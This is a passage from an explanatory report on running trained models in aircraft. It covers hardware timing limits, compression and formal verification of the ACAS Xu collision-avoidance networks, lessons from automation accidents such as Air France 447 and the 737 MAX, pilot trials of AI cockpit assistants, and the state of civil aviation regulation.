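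Memory also limits speed, because a typical language model has to read nearly all its weights to produce each fragment of a word. If the memory delivers 50 GB a second, reading 14 GB of weights takes 0.28 seconds, so an answer of 40 fragments takes about 11 seconds.

### Why a good average is not enough

Many aircraft functions have a deadline, and engineers have to show that the software always meets it. Consumer software mostly needs a good average speed, and a phone's owner hardly notices if face recognition occasionally takes half a second longer. To show that aircraft software meets its deadlines, engineers establish a worst-case execution time, an upper limit on how long a program can take on a given processor. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks in safety-related work, where predictions have to be on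 time as well as correct.

An airliner on approach flies at roughly 70 metres a second. If a position estimate from its landing camera arrives 200 milliseconds late, the aircraft has already flown about 70 × 0.2 = 14 metres past that position. Software can correct for a known delay by moving the estimate forward along the flight path, but it can do little if the estimate hasn't arrived.

If a system processes 20 images a second and one in a million misses its deadline, a late image will occur about once every 14 hours of use. A single late image may be harmless because the next one follows 50 milliseconds later, but whatever delayed the first could easily delay the next few as well.

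In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) ran the same collision-avoidance logic on a desktop computer and on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure for one job. The desktop was faster on average, at 0.45 microseconds against 1.4, but its slowest run took 2,640 microseconds, while the FPGA's slowest took 2.2. The average is misleading for a function with a tight deadline, because every run has to finish in time. The FPGA is clearly the better choice for such a function, although even its slowest measured run is not a proven limit.

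To prove a limit on a program's running time, engineers can find the longest path through the program and add up the longest time that each instruction on it could take. Neural networks suit this method quite well because a typical network does the same multiplications for every input. The processor makes the limit harder to prove, because the time it takes to read a number depends on where that number is stored and what else is using the memory.

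### Shared memory and graphics processors

The processors, or cores, on a multicore chip usually share main memory and often a cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. Suppose a read takes 10 nanoseconds from the cache and 100 from main memory. A program that makes 100,000 reads spends 1 millisecond on them if everything is in the cache. If a program on another core has pushed all that data out, the same reads take 10 milliseconds. Unless engineers can show how much data the other program might displace, they have to assume the longer time. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) proposes a way to calculate this interference more precisely and add it to the program's own worst-case time.

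Regulators accept multicore chips, but applicants have to identify how one core can slow another and show that the software still meets its deadlines despite this interference. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (2026) cites the two main guidance documents, a 2016 position paper called CAST-32A and its European successor, AMC 20-193.

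One solution is to give each core a fixed turn on the connection to memory. *MultiVic* (2025) describes this as typical of multicore systems built for real-time work. With four cores and one-microsecond turns, no core waits more than about four microseconds for its turn. This wastes some capacity, because a core's turn goes unused when the core has nothing to read.

Graphics processors (GPUs) carry out thousands of calculations at once, which makes them very good at running neural networks. They also share memory, and outsiders can see little of how the chip schedules its work. According to *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026), engineers therefore have to make more pessimistic timing estimates. If a job never takes more than 10 milliseconds but engineers can only prove a limit of 40, they have to reserve 40, and the chip is idle for at least three quarters of that time. The paper's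 method reduces the calculated worst case by up to 32.8% compared with existing methods, but it doesn't make the chip's scheduling any easier to see.

Running one network at a time makes a GPU more predictable, but *DARIS* (2025) points out that it also reduces throughput. The lost throughput is a problem for safety because designers may want several different networks to vote on each answer, and three networks need about three times as much computing as one.

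The main processor can cause delays too, since it normally launches each job on the GPU. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) tested this with background work such as logging and health monitoring, and found occasional delays even when a process had a core to itself. Keeping the whole processing loop on the GPU made the timing steadier, but this result comes from repeated measurements on a workstation card and doesn't prove a limit on how long delays can be.

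### Why a smaller model needs new tests

Shrinking a model to fit an aircraft computer, by removing connections or rounding its weights, can change its answers. Suppose a model scores a left turn at 10.04 and a right turn at 10.02, and chooses the turn with the higher score. If the computer rounds to one decimal place, the two turns tie at 10.0.

Julian and colleagues removed connections from a collision-avoidance network 2% at a time, starting with the smallest weights and retraining after each step. With 40% of the connections gone, the advice had changed only slightly. At 60% the share of wrong advice had doubled, and at 80% the advice changed drastically. The changes were scattered over the whole range of encounters, because a weight in an early layer can affect everything calculated after it. Testers therefore have to retest the whole network after shrinking it, preferably on the processor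 the aircraft will use.

### ACAS Xu: a table too big for the aircraft

The network in that experiment was a compressed version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its horizontal logic takes seven inputs: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, the speeds of both, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The output is either "clear of conflict" or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second.

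Engineers did not write these choices one by one. They modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various possible next situations with stated probabilities, and a computer calculated a score for every action in every situation. The scores took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning out the table by a factor of 180 left 120 million situations with five scores each:

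120 million × 5 × 4 bytes = 2.4 GB

Julian and colleagues judged that old avionics could accommodate something under 120 MB. They trained a network with about 600,000 parameters, which takes only 2.4 MB, to reproduce the table's scores. With ordinary training, the network's average error was small, but it often swapped the best action with the second best. Penalising errors more heavily when they could change the advice raised the share of turn advice that the network preserved from 72–74% to 90–94%. Overall, the network disagreed with the table in 2.02% of situations. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.55 for the table. The researchers attribute this improvement to smoother behaviour between the table's grid points.

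But the network was 50 times slower than the table. One calculation took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, and an encounter with up to 30 other aircraft could require hundreds of calculations within a second. 500 calculations would take 0.3 seconds on that computer and 3 seconds on a processor a tenth as fast.

The solution was to train 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical timings and five possible previous pieces of advice, and to run only the relevant one. This was slightly faster than using the table. The first set of networks had a near-collision rate about 25% higher than an updated table's. Two changes to the training brought the rate just below the table's, but the networks still reversed the direction of a turn more often (in 3.1% of encounters, against 2.7% for the table).

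### What verification found

Most situations need no turn, so an overall error rate of 2% can hide a much higher rate where the advice matters most. When Boniol and colleagues compared five of the published networks with ACAS Xu tables, the networks matched the tables in 92–99% of the situations that needed no turn but only 57–70% of those that did. These figures may overstate the errors caused by compression, because the networks may have been trained on a different version of the tables. These tables cover about 450 million situations, compared with 120 million in 2018.

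In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove properties of the 45 networks. Each unit in these networks outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is effectively on or off. With 300 units, a solver might have to consider 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by temporarily allowing values that violate the output rule. It repairs these values as it searches, and splits the problem into cases only when repairs keep failing.

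The solver proved that none of the 42 networks it checked would output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. It ran out of time trying to prove that one network would never order a strong turn when vertical separation was large. It also found an input for which one network contradicted the table. The solver used ordinary computer arithmetic, so rounding errors could affect the proofs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which engineers often use for images.

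Proofs also depend on choosing the right property. Katz and colleagues had proved for one network that a nearby aircraft approaching from the left always leads to a strong right turn. Boniol and colleagues found that this is false for two of the five original tables. Both results can be right because each network covers only one previous piece of advice and one vertical timing, but the property isn't a general rule of the system.

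More seriously, these proofs cover only one decision at a time, while avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from near collisions, second by second, to see whether any could begin with the aircraft safely apart. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the network's advice and another aircraft that flew straight. They usually found a failure in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the network turned it back.

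Random testing could easily have missed some of these cases. In encounters where the vertical separation was shrinking, 1.5 million simulations produced an average of only 0.07 failures. When Bak and Tran rounded the inputs to a finite set of values and limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they could prove the networks safe. At 964 feet per second, they found a failure of the original networks. Their results apply to an early prototype under idealised conditions, but a low average collision rate does not prove that a system never causes a collision.

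### The safety net

Designers can keep the parts of the original table that the network gets wrong as a "safety net." A small program first checks whether the current situation is on a list of known errors. If it is, the system uses the table's advice, and otherwise it runs the network. Most runtime monitors estimate when a network might be wrong, but this program uses a list of errors found in advance.

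The 2026 safety-net study by Christensen and colleagues applied this to two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres. The researchers varied the networks' depth, width, type of unit and form of output, and trained each combination five times. They tested the networks on the training data, which is reasonable here because the network only has to memorise a finite table, but would normally be a serious mistake. The best designs had three to five hidden layers with roughly 50 to 100 units each.

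| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in the table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain table of advice, one byte per situation (calculated) | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Both systems would fit into 512 MB and reproduce the table exactly at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more efficient storage would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB (one MiB is about 1.05 million bytes).

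The last row of the table weakens the case for using a network here. The final networks output only the best advice, without meaningful scores, and a plain list of that advice would take less space than either safety net as built. The paper reports size reductions of up to almost a thousandfold, but it compares its small systems with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X needs. The full system's tables would be up to 10,000 times larger, and Christensen and colleagues say that their sizes are not estimates for a real product.

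The guarantee also covers only the grid points, and the software rounds each measurement to the nearest one. The horizontal system has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, which would be 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. At that spacing, rounding could misplace an aircraft 10,000 feet away by nearly 800 feet sideways. Bak and Tran define a near collision as a separation of less than 500 feet. An earlier safety net, from 2021, covered the continuous regions between points, but only for fixed speeds and one vertical timing.

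The reported times of 20 and 46 microseconds per decision are well within the one-second budget. These are averages from a workstation, so they are weak evidence of the worst case on an aircraft computer, but the margin is so large that a much slower processor would probably still meet the budget.

Boniol and colleagues turn each table into a binary decision diagram rather than a network. The diagram is a chain of yes-or-no questions that merges branches leading to the same result. It reproduces the advice exactly in 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, compared with 944 MB for the original. This is probably the better solution for this job, because it is small and exact and engineers can check its properties directly. But like the 2026 safety net, it drops the scores, which ACAS Xu uses to weigh several aircraft at once.

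Neither approach works for a landing camera, because nobody has a table of correct answers for every possible image of a runway. In *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues cite a similar limit on certified backup controllers, which work only if a conventional algorithm can do the job and reliably judge the model's behaviour.

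### What is flying now

Most recent installations keep AI software separate from the flight-critical computers. Mobility Engineering's *Are Military Avionics Systems Ready for Artificial Intelligence?* (August 2025) describes several, including Saab's Gripen E fighter, which separates the 10% of its code that is flight-critical from the 90% that handles tactics. This separation let Saab add an AI agent from the German company Helsing for test flights without rebuilding the flight-critical code.

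A Leonardo AW139 helicopter flew autonomously in a similar way in May 2025. Software from Near Earth Autonomy planned the flight and sent commands to the existing Honeywell autopilot, which flew the helicopter. Honeywell says it often prefers to use certified hardware because this reduces the need for new approvals. Near Earth's software relied mostly on computer vision techniques and included only some AI recognition, so the flight provides little evidence about running large models on aircraft computers.

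On the civil side, Universal Avionics introduced a small computer called Aperture in October 2024. It analyses video from several cameras, adds position reports from other aircraft and shows visual cues to the pilot. Acubed, an Airbus research centre in California, runs a vision-based landing system in real time on a King Air test aircraft, with a conventional Garmin autopilot to keep the aircraft within safe limits. However, the article reports no civil approval for a computer running a trained model in a safety-critical function.

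### What better hardware would solve

Memory is the easiest limit to overcome as hardware improves. The 2.4 GB table that started the work on ACAS Xu would fit on a cheap modern phone, and it remained a problem for aircraft mainly because new hardware is expensive to approve. Newer chips also do more calculations per watt, which eases the limits on power and cooling, though developers tend to use up the gain with larger models.

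Software on a faster chip still needs a proven worst-case running time, and the proof can be harder if more of the chip's memory is shared or less of its scheduling is visible. Specialised hardware looks more promising. The FPGA in Boniol and colleagues' test had very steady timing, but the diagram for a single table took up over 70% of its on-chip memory, so a large image network would be much harder to fit. A model also has to be tested again on each new processor, because small differences in rounding can change its output.

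Sending the work to a computer on the ground avoids most limits on size and power but adds delay. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 km above the equator, so a request and its answer travel at least 144,000 km. At the speed of light this takes 0.48 seconds, in which an aircraft on approach covers 34 metres. Links through low-orbit satellites or ground stations are much quicker, but sending images also takes a lot of bandwidth. Twenty uncompressed one-megapixel colour images a second require 480 megabits per second.

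A data link is still useful for work that can wait, such as replanning a route or analysing engine data. Acubed's engineers use one to send new software to their King Air in flight and download the results, while keeping that software away from safety-critical systems. A link is much less useful for landing or avoiding a collision, because any link can fail and an enemy can jam a military one. The aircraft would still need an onboard system that could finish the manoeuvre or abandon it safely.

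## How should an AI assistant inform and alert the crew?

An assistant can be accurate and timely and still make a flight less safe, because pilots may miss its output, misread it or believe it too readily. Suppose a crew working alone misses 4 of every 100 problems, and an assistant misses 5. If the pilots keep checking as carefully as before, and their misses are unrelated to the assistant's, only 0.2 problems in 100 get past both. But if they come to depend on the assistant and catch only a tenth of what it misses, 4.5 in 100 get through, more than the crew would miss alone.

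### How automation can weaken a crew

A pilot flying by hand constantly sees and feels how the aircraft responds, but a pilot watching an autopilot has to look for this information, and has little reason to when nothing has gone wrong for hours. If the autopilot then disconnects, the pilot has to take control while working out what is happening, often in conditions that were too difficult for the automation.

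Mode confusion occurs when the automation is doing something other than what the pilot thinks it is doing. On the Airbus A320, one knob sets either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. Early versions displayed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". At 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 800 feet per minute, so a pilot who meant to set the angle but set the rate instead would descend about four times as fast as intended. French investigators considered this confusion a likely explanation for the crash of an A320 near Strasbourg in 1992.

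Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, when a pilot overlooks a problem because no alert has sounded, and errors of commission, when a pilot follows wrong advice. Frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect by leading pilots to ignore real ones.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate because they regard operators as unreliable, but designers also make mistakes, which become part of the system. Designers also leave operators with whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, and these may be an awkward collection.

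Operators then mainly monitor the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Taking over requires manual skills, which fade without practice, and an understanding of the current situation, which takes time to build. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. An autopilot might correct for ice on the wings until it reaches its limit and disconnects, leaving the pilot with an aircraft that is already close to going out of control.

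If a computer was given a job because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, the operator can't check it by repeating its work in real time. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look reasonable. Bainbridge also pointed out that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

Airline accident rates fell a great deal as cockpit automation spread, and none of the above shows that automation does more harm than good. Bainbridge's argument is better understood as a reason to design for the tasks left to operators and to give them regular practice at those tasks.

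### Air France 447: a sudden handover

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. According to the final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected within seconds. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which is when the wings lose much of their lift. The captain had left for a rest break a few minutes earlier.

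The two remaining pilots noticed they had lost their speed readings but did not follow the procedure for it. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The readings were wrong for about a minute at most, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

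The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data from the stall sensors. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose enough to restart the warning. The cockpit also lacked a clear message that the speed readings disagreed. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows pilots how to steer, disappeared and returned several times, and the BEA thought the bars might have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up.

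The pilots had not practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. The automation disconnected, as it should have once it no longer had valid data, but the crew then had to find the cause among confusing signals.

### MCAS: a hidden function and a false reading

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to adjust how the aircraft handled when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. When the angle became too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS.

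On 29 October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's final report describes how MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the captain countered it with the trim switches on his control column. MCAS could start again five seconds after each correction. Soon after the captain handed over to the first officer, the crew lost control of the aircraft, and all 189 people aboard died.

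Boeing had rated unwanted MCAS movement as a major failure in normal flight, partly because it expected pilots to recognise and correct the movement within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the other effects of a faulty sensor. In the real failure, the control column shook to warn of a stall while other alerts showed that speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crew had to find the important problem among several symptoms of a single bad reading.

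The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had more information when MCAS activated on 10 March 2019, because Boeing had sent airlines instructions after the first crash. They switched off the electric trim as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel far enough. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS activated again, and 157 people died. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but argued that Ethiopia's report paid too little attention to how the crew managed the aircraft's speed. The two views are compatible, because a design that depends on crews correcting it quickly and accurately also depends on them doing everything else well at the same time.

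### What transfers to machine learning

The accidents are good evidence of how people respond to an unexplained handover, conflicting alerts or a function they don't know about, and a trained model could put a crew in the same position. They don't show how often trained models fail, because neither aircraft used machine learning.

Trained models may fail differently from earlier automation. The A330's computers detected bad data and disconnected, but a trained model can give a wrong answer with high confidence and no alert. Engineers could also read and rewrite the rules that made MCAS repeat its commands. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors, activates only once per high-angle event and leaves pilots enough control to counter it. A model that misreads certain runway images has no comparable rule for engineers to change.

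Unlike older warning systems, trained models might combine several alerts into one likely cause, or find the relevant page of a manual within seconds. This could have helped any of these crews if the suggested cause had been correct and had come early enough.

### One diversion, two interfaces

Diverting to another airport is a good test for an assistant, because pilots usually have some time to think and there may be several acceptable answers. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) had 32 professional pilots make a series of diversion decisions in an A320 simulator. In one scenario, a power failure closes Hamburg's airport about an hour before a flight from Sharm El Sheikh is due to land there.

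With the first interface, the pilot selects the type of emergency on a tablet. The tablet then shows a ranked table of nearby airports, with up to three recommendations and Hanover at the top. Hanover is the usual alternative to Hamburg and has good ground connections, so the pilot looks for a reason to reject it and finds none in the table. But the ranking doesn't account for traffic. Other flights bound for Hamburg also need somewhere to land, and Hanover filled up in the real event that inspired the scenario.

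With the second interface, the table is available throughout the flight, and yellow or red cells mark possible problems at each airport, so the pilot can prepare for an emergency. When Hamburg closes, the highlighting updates, but the system doesn't recommend an airport. The pilot has to draw up a list, perhaps Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig, and has more reason to ask the airline and air traffic control for information that isn't in the table.

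The researchers also tested a plain table without coloured cells or recommendations, and a combination of the two interfaces. Eight pilots used each version.

| Interface | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved in an engine-failure scenario, compared with the plain table |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
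| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

The aids clearly helped after the engine failure, although the time saved with recommendations alone was not statistically significant at the 5% level. In a medical emergency over the sea, pilots with both forms of help decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, but this evidence is weaker still. Many of them had already chosen Casablanca during the cruise, and the recommendation only confirmed their plan.

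The increase in over-reliance is worrying but uncertain. Only the group with recommendations differed significantly from the plain-table group (one-sided p = 0.02), and a simple correction for three comparisons would raise that to 0.06. The difference between six pilots and three could also easily be due to chance. The recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula, not a trained model, but pilots would have had trouble working out why either produced a particular ranking.

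### Options or a single recommendation

In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations call for assistants to offer options, never a fixed outcome, and for the pilot to choose one and start any action that follows. This is sensible for diversions but would be dangerous as a universal rule. An airliner's collision-avoidance system gives one instruction, such as "climb", and pilots have about five seconds to start responding. Choosing from a list of manoeuvres would use up much of that time.

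Offering several options doesn't prevent over-reliance either. Nine of the pilots who chose Hanover could see up to three recommendations and every other airport in the table, yet they settled on the first in the list. Designers could let pilots make their own choice before showing a ranking, as some participants suggested, but this takes longer and would be unsuitable in an urgent emergency.

Even a small convenience, such as a prefilled entry, can act as a recommendation. Honeywell's Anthem cockpit can prefill items such as a heading or radio frequency, according to the US business aviation association (NBAA, 2025). This saves typing, but the pilot still has to notice if the suggested frequency is wrong.

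### When to alert

When a fault is rare, even an accurate detector can give mostly false alerts. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of faults but gives a false alert on 1% of normal flights. Over 10,000 flights, crews will see about one real alert and 100 false ones, and they may reasonably start to doubt the detector.

The FAA's rule on crew alerting for large aircraft, 25.1322, ranks alerts by urgency. A warning requires immediate awareness and immediate action, a caution requires immediate awareness and later action, and an advisory requires awareness and possibly later action. Warnings and cautions must use at least two senses, such as sight and hearing, and designers must minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. The 737 MAX did not have to meet all of this rule because the FAA approved it as a version of an older aircraft.

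An AI assistant should fit its messages into this ranking. If an engine fails during take-off, a message about cheaper fuel at another airport can wait. Airliners already hold back many less important alerts during take-off and landing. An assistant can also prepare the crew during quiet periods, as the continuous table did, instead of offering all its information when workload is highest.

The colour of an alert also affects how much attention pilots give it. The diversion system marked slightly wet runways, including Berlin's, in red. Pilots who saw the plain table treated this condition as unimportant, but many who saw coloured cells found the red hard to ignore, even when they considered the runway safe.

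### How to show uncertainty

A confidence score is useful only if it matches the system's performance. About nine in ten of the answers a system gives with 90% confidence should be right. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which confidence scores improved people's reliance on AI, but the runway-monitoring research showed that neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence scores.

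A confidence score also covers only the factors in the calculation. An assistant could report 95% confidence that Hanover has suitable weather and a long enough runway without having any data on whether the airport has room for another aircraft. A label reading "traffic not included" would be more helpful than the percentage. For fuel, a range is easier to act on than a confidence score. If the aircraft needs 1.5 tonnes left on landing and the assistant predicts between 1.4 and 2.1 tonnes, the pilot can see that the plan might fail.

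### How much explanation fits the time available

In the diversion study, 17 of the 32 pilots asked what the system had taken into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach. Only three asked why it had given a particular recommendation. Most AI researchers who study explanations, however, concentrate on how a model reached its answer.

The crew may not have time to read an explanation. At 200 words a minute, a pilot needs 18 seconds to read 60 words, and an airliner on approach flies about 1,260 metres in that time. Speech leaves the eyes free but can interfere with radio calls. An assistant should therefore begin with the action and the main reason, for example "Divert to Berlin: Hanover full", and let the pilot ask for more. With an hour of fuel to spare, the pilot can examine the weather, runway and maintenance facilities at each airport.

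A convincing explanation can also make a wrong answer more dangerous, because the pilot may be more likely to accept it. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined failed attempts by language models to carry out emergency procedures. Several models gave similar reasons for wrong actions, which were plausible as general aviation knowledge but conflicted with the handbook for the particular aircraft. A quotation from the relevant handbook page would give the pilot something to check.

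### How to override

Pilots need an immediate and obvious way to stop any system that can move the controls. On the 737, pulling back on the column stopped other automatic nose-down trim, but not MCAS. The trim switches stopped MCAS only temporarily, and the cutout switches also disabled the electric trim that the pilots needed to recover. An override should therefore stay in force until the pilot changes it, show clearly that it is active, and leave the pilot able to control the aircraft.

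An assistant that only gives advice is easier to override, because the pilot can ignore it. But it should also accept corrections. If a pilot enters that Hanover is full, the system should remove it from the list and not recommend it again. ECA and IFALPA warn that unclear liability could lead pilots to make decisions that protect them from blame. A pilot who knows that the system records every rejected recommendation might follow a doubtful one because that would be easier to defend afterwards.

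### Language models in the cockpit

Language models can answer questions in ordinary words, but they can also invent information. Retrieval-augmented generation can reduce this risk by finding relevant passages in approved documents and giving them to the model along with the question. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant of this kind, built at Stanford University for a simulated A320neo. The assistant splits manuals into short, overlapping passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then gives OpenAI's GPT-4o the ten passages closest in meaning to the question, together with flight data, cockpit alerts, weather and nearby airports.

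Three professional pilots flew two scenarios. In one, a fuel imbalance suggested a leak, and the assistant ranked possible diversion airports. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on the final approach to Seattle in poor weather, and the assistant advised the crew to continue the landing. The pilots liked the overview of possible airports, and those who followed the advice resolved the problem sooner. All three wanted to speak to the assistant instead of typing. The trial is useful for improving the design, but it provides little evidence about safety because it had so few pilots and no comparison group.

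In a larger Stanford trial, 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a real Learjet through two scenarios, with and without an AI assistant on an iPad. The researchers wanted to measure the pilots' workload, decisions and how well they diagnosed faults. They were still analysing the results in January, according to *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026).

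*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that changes its guidance according to the pilot's mental workload. A sensor on the forehead measures blood oxygen in the front of the brain, software classifies the workload as too low, too high or about right, and a small language model chooses between text, sound and visual cues. Eight licensed pilots completed preflight checks for a Black Hawk helicopter in virtual reality with the adaptive system, with randomly chosen cues, and with only a checklist and error alerts.

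The adaptive system kept the load on working memory in the desired range more often than either alternative, but the pilots made about 36% fewer errors with the checklist alone. The researchers suggest that the guidance may have made pilots complacent. The paper's summary also mentions shorter completion times, but the differences were not statistically significant. A lower workload is therefore not enough to show that an assistant makes a crew safer.

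Yuan and colleagues had twelve language models operate simulated cockpit controls, without pilots, in 73 emergency tasks based on the handbooks of two light aircraft. Each model tried every task three times. The best model completed every requirement without breaking a safety rule in 72.6% of attempts, but it did so all three times on only 53.4% of the tasks.

In two thirds of the failures across all models, the model achieved the critical goals but left other requirements unfinished. A busy crew would find these failures particularly hard to notice, because the engine might be running again while a switch remained in the wrong position. The models had no access to the emergency procedures and relied on general knowledge. The scores are strong evidence against using them without the procedures, but an assistant with the correct checklist might do much better.

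### Other trials with pilots

More limited assistants may be easier to get right. SafeTEAM, a European research project, tested one that monitors whether an aircraft is stable on approach to landing. Airline pilots used it in a simulator at the Technical University of Munich, and the project reported better compliance with the rules on when to abandon a landing. The result is encouraging because the task is well defined and the correct response is usually clear.

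Germany's aerospace centre, DLR, tested a broader assistant called AIR-DA, which follows air traffic control instructions, supports decisions during the cruise and helps prepare for landing. In autumn 2025, 21 commercial pilots flew three scenarios with and without it. The researchers tracked the pilots' eye movements and decisions and measured their workload and awareness, but DLR (2025) reported no results that November. Another European project claims that flight trials confirmed that its digital co-pilot can reduce workload, but DLR's *DARWIN* page gives no figures. Both projects anticipate flights with fewer pilots, which would leave one less person to catch an assistant's mistakes.

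### Human-factors guidance and FOR-DEC AI

The FAA's Rule 25.1302 already requires cockpit equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously where this affects the crew's tasks, and to let pilots intervene and manage their own errors. A language model that completes a procedure on one attempt and leaves out a step on the next would be unlikely to meet the first requirement. The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, in contrast to Europe's talk of teaming.

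Under EASA's 2024 guidance, designers should fit each explanation to the user's task and the time available, and provide more detail on request. This is good advice, but designers must still find out by experiment how much a crew can absorb in a given emergency.

The Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial has built a recent prototype, FOR-DEC AI, to organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty for the crew. Its structure comes from FOR-DEC, a method that many airlines already teach. The name stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check, and the hyphen marks a pause for thought before the decision. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the prototype was one of ten finalists at EASA's AI Days in Cologne in September. The company says that the pilot remains the decision-maker and can trace the system's reasoning.

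Developers entered by questionnaire, and EASA accepted only the first 50 entries, so reaching the final was not a safety approval. Kairos Aeroespacial's *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, a brochure for investors, claims validation in an Airbus A350 simulator but does not give the number of pilots, their tasks or the results. It also says the system brings order "within seconds" when there is smoke in the cockpit. Crews begin such an emergency with memorised actions, such as putting on oxygen masks, so a six-step analysis is more likely to help with the diversion that follows.

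A convincing test would compare crews using FOR-DEC AI with crews using a plain table of the same information. At least one scenario should depend on a fact the software doesn't have, as the Hamburg diversion did.

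## What will civil regulators let AI do in flight?

An assistant that passed such a test would still need a regulator's approval before a manufacturer could build it into an airliner. By autumn 2026 EASA and the FAA had not finished general rules for trained models, and neither had announced approving such a model for a safety-critical job in a crewed civil aircraft. Even without general rules, a regulator can set requirements for a single product, and some developers are seeking approval this way for systems that warn or assist a pilot. Replacing one of an airliner's two pilots is much further off and far more contested.

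### Which rules are binding

Airworthiness law already applies to any equipment built into an aircraft, and the limits on failure rates are the same when a neural network does the job. US and European operating rules also require at least two pilots on an airliner.

If the existing rules don't fit a new feature, the FAA can write special conditions for one type of aircraft. It proposed some in October 2026 for an Embraer system that raises the nose at take-off and controls pitch and bank at the start of the climb. The existing rules assume that a pilot does this, so they allow for differences in technique. AVweb's *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System* reports that under the proposed conditions, the FAA would instead look at errors from sensors and system tolerances. With both engines working, the system could add no more than 1% to the take-off distance.

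Embraer applied in December 2021, almost five years before the FAA proposed the conditions, though Embraer's own development work may account for much of that time. Even the final conditions will only specify what Embraer has to demonstrate. AVweb does not describe the system as machine learning. A trained model would need similar conditions, and the applicant and the regulator would also have to agree on what evidence can replace readable code.

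Most of the documents that people cite as "AI rules" for aviation have no binding force yet.

| Document | Position in autumn 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Existing airworthiness and crew rules | In force | Binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 108 | Law since August 2024, with duties phased in | Tells EU rule-makers what to take into account when they write aviation rules |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March; EASA's responses still to come | Proposal |
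| EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Guidance |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August | Draft guidance |
| FAA's AI safety roadmap | Published in 2024 | Plan |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Voluntary industry standard, once published |

### EASA's first proposal

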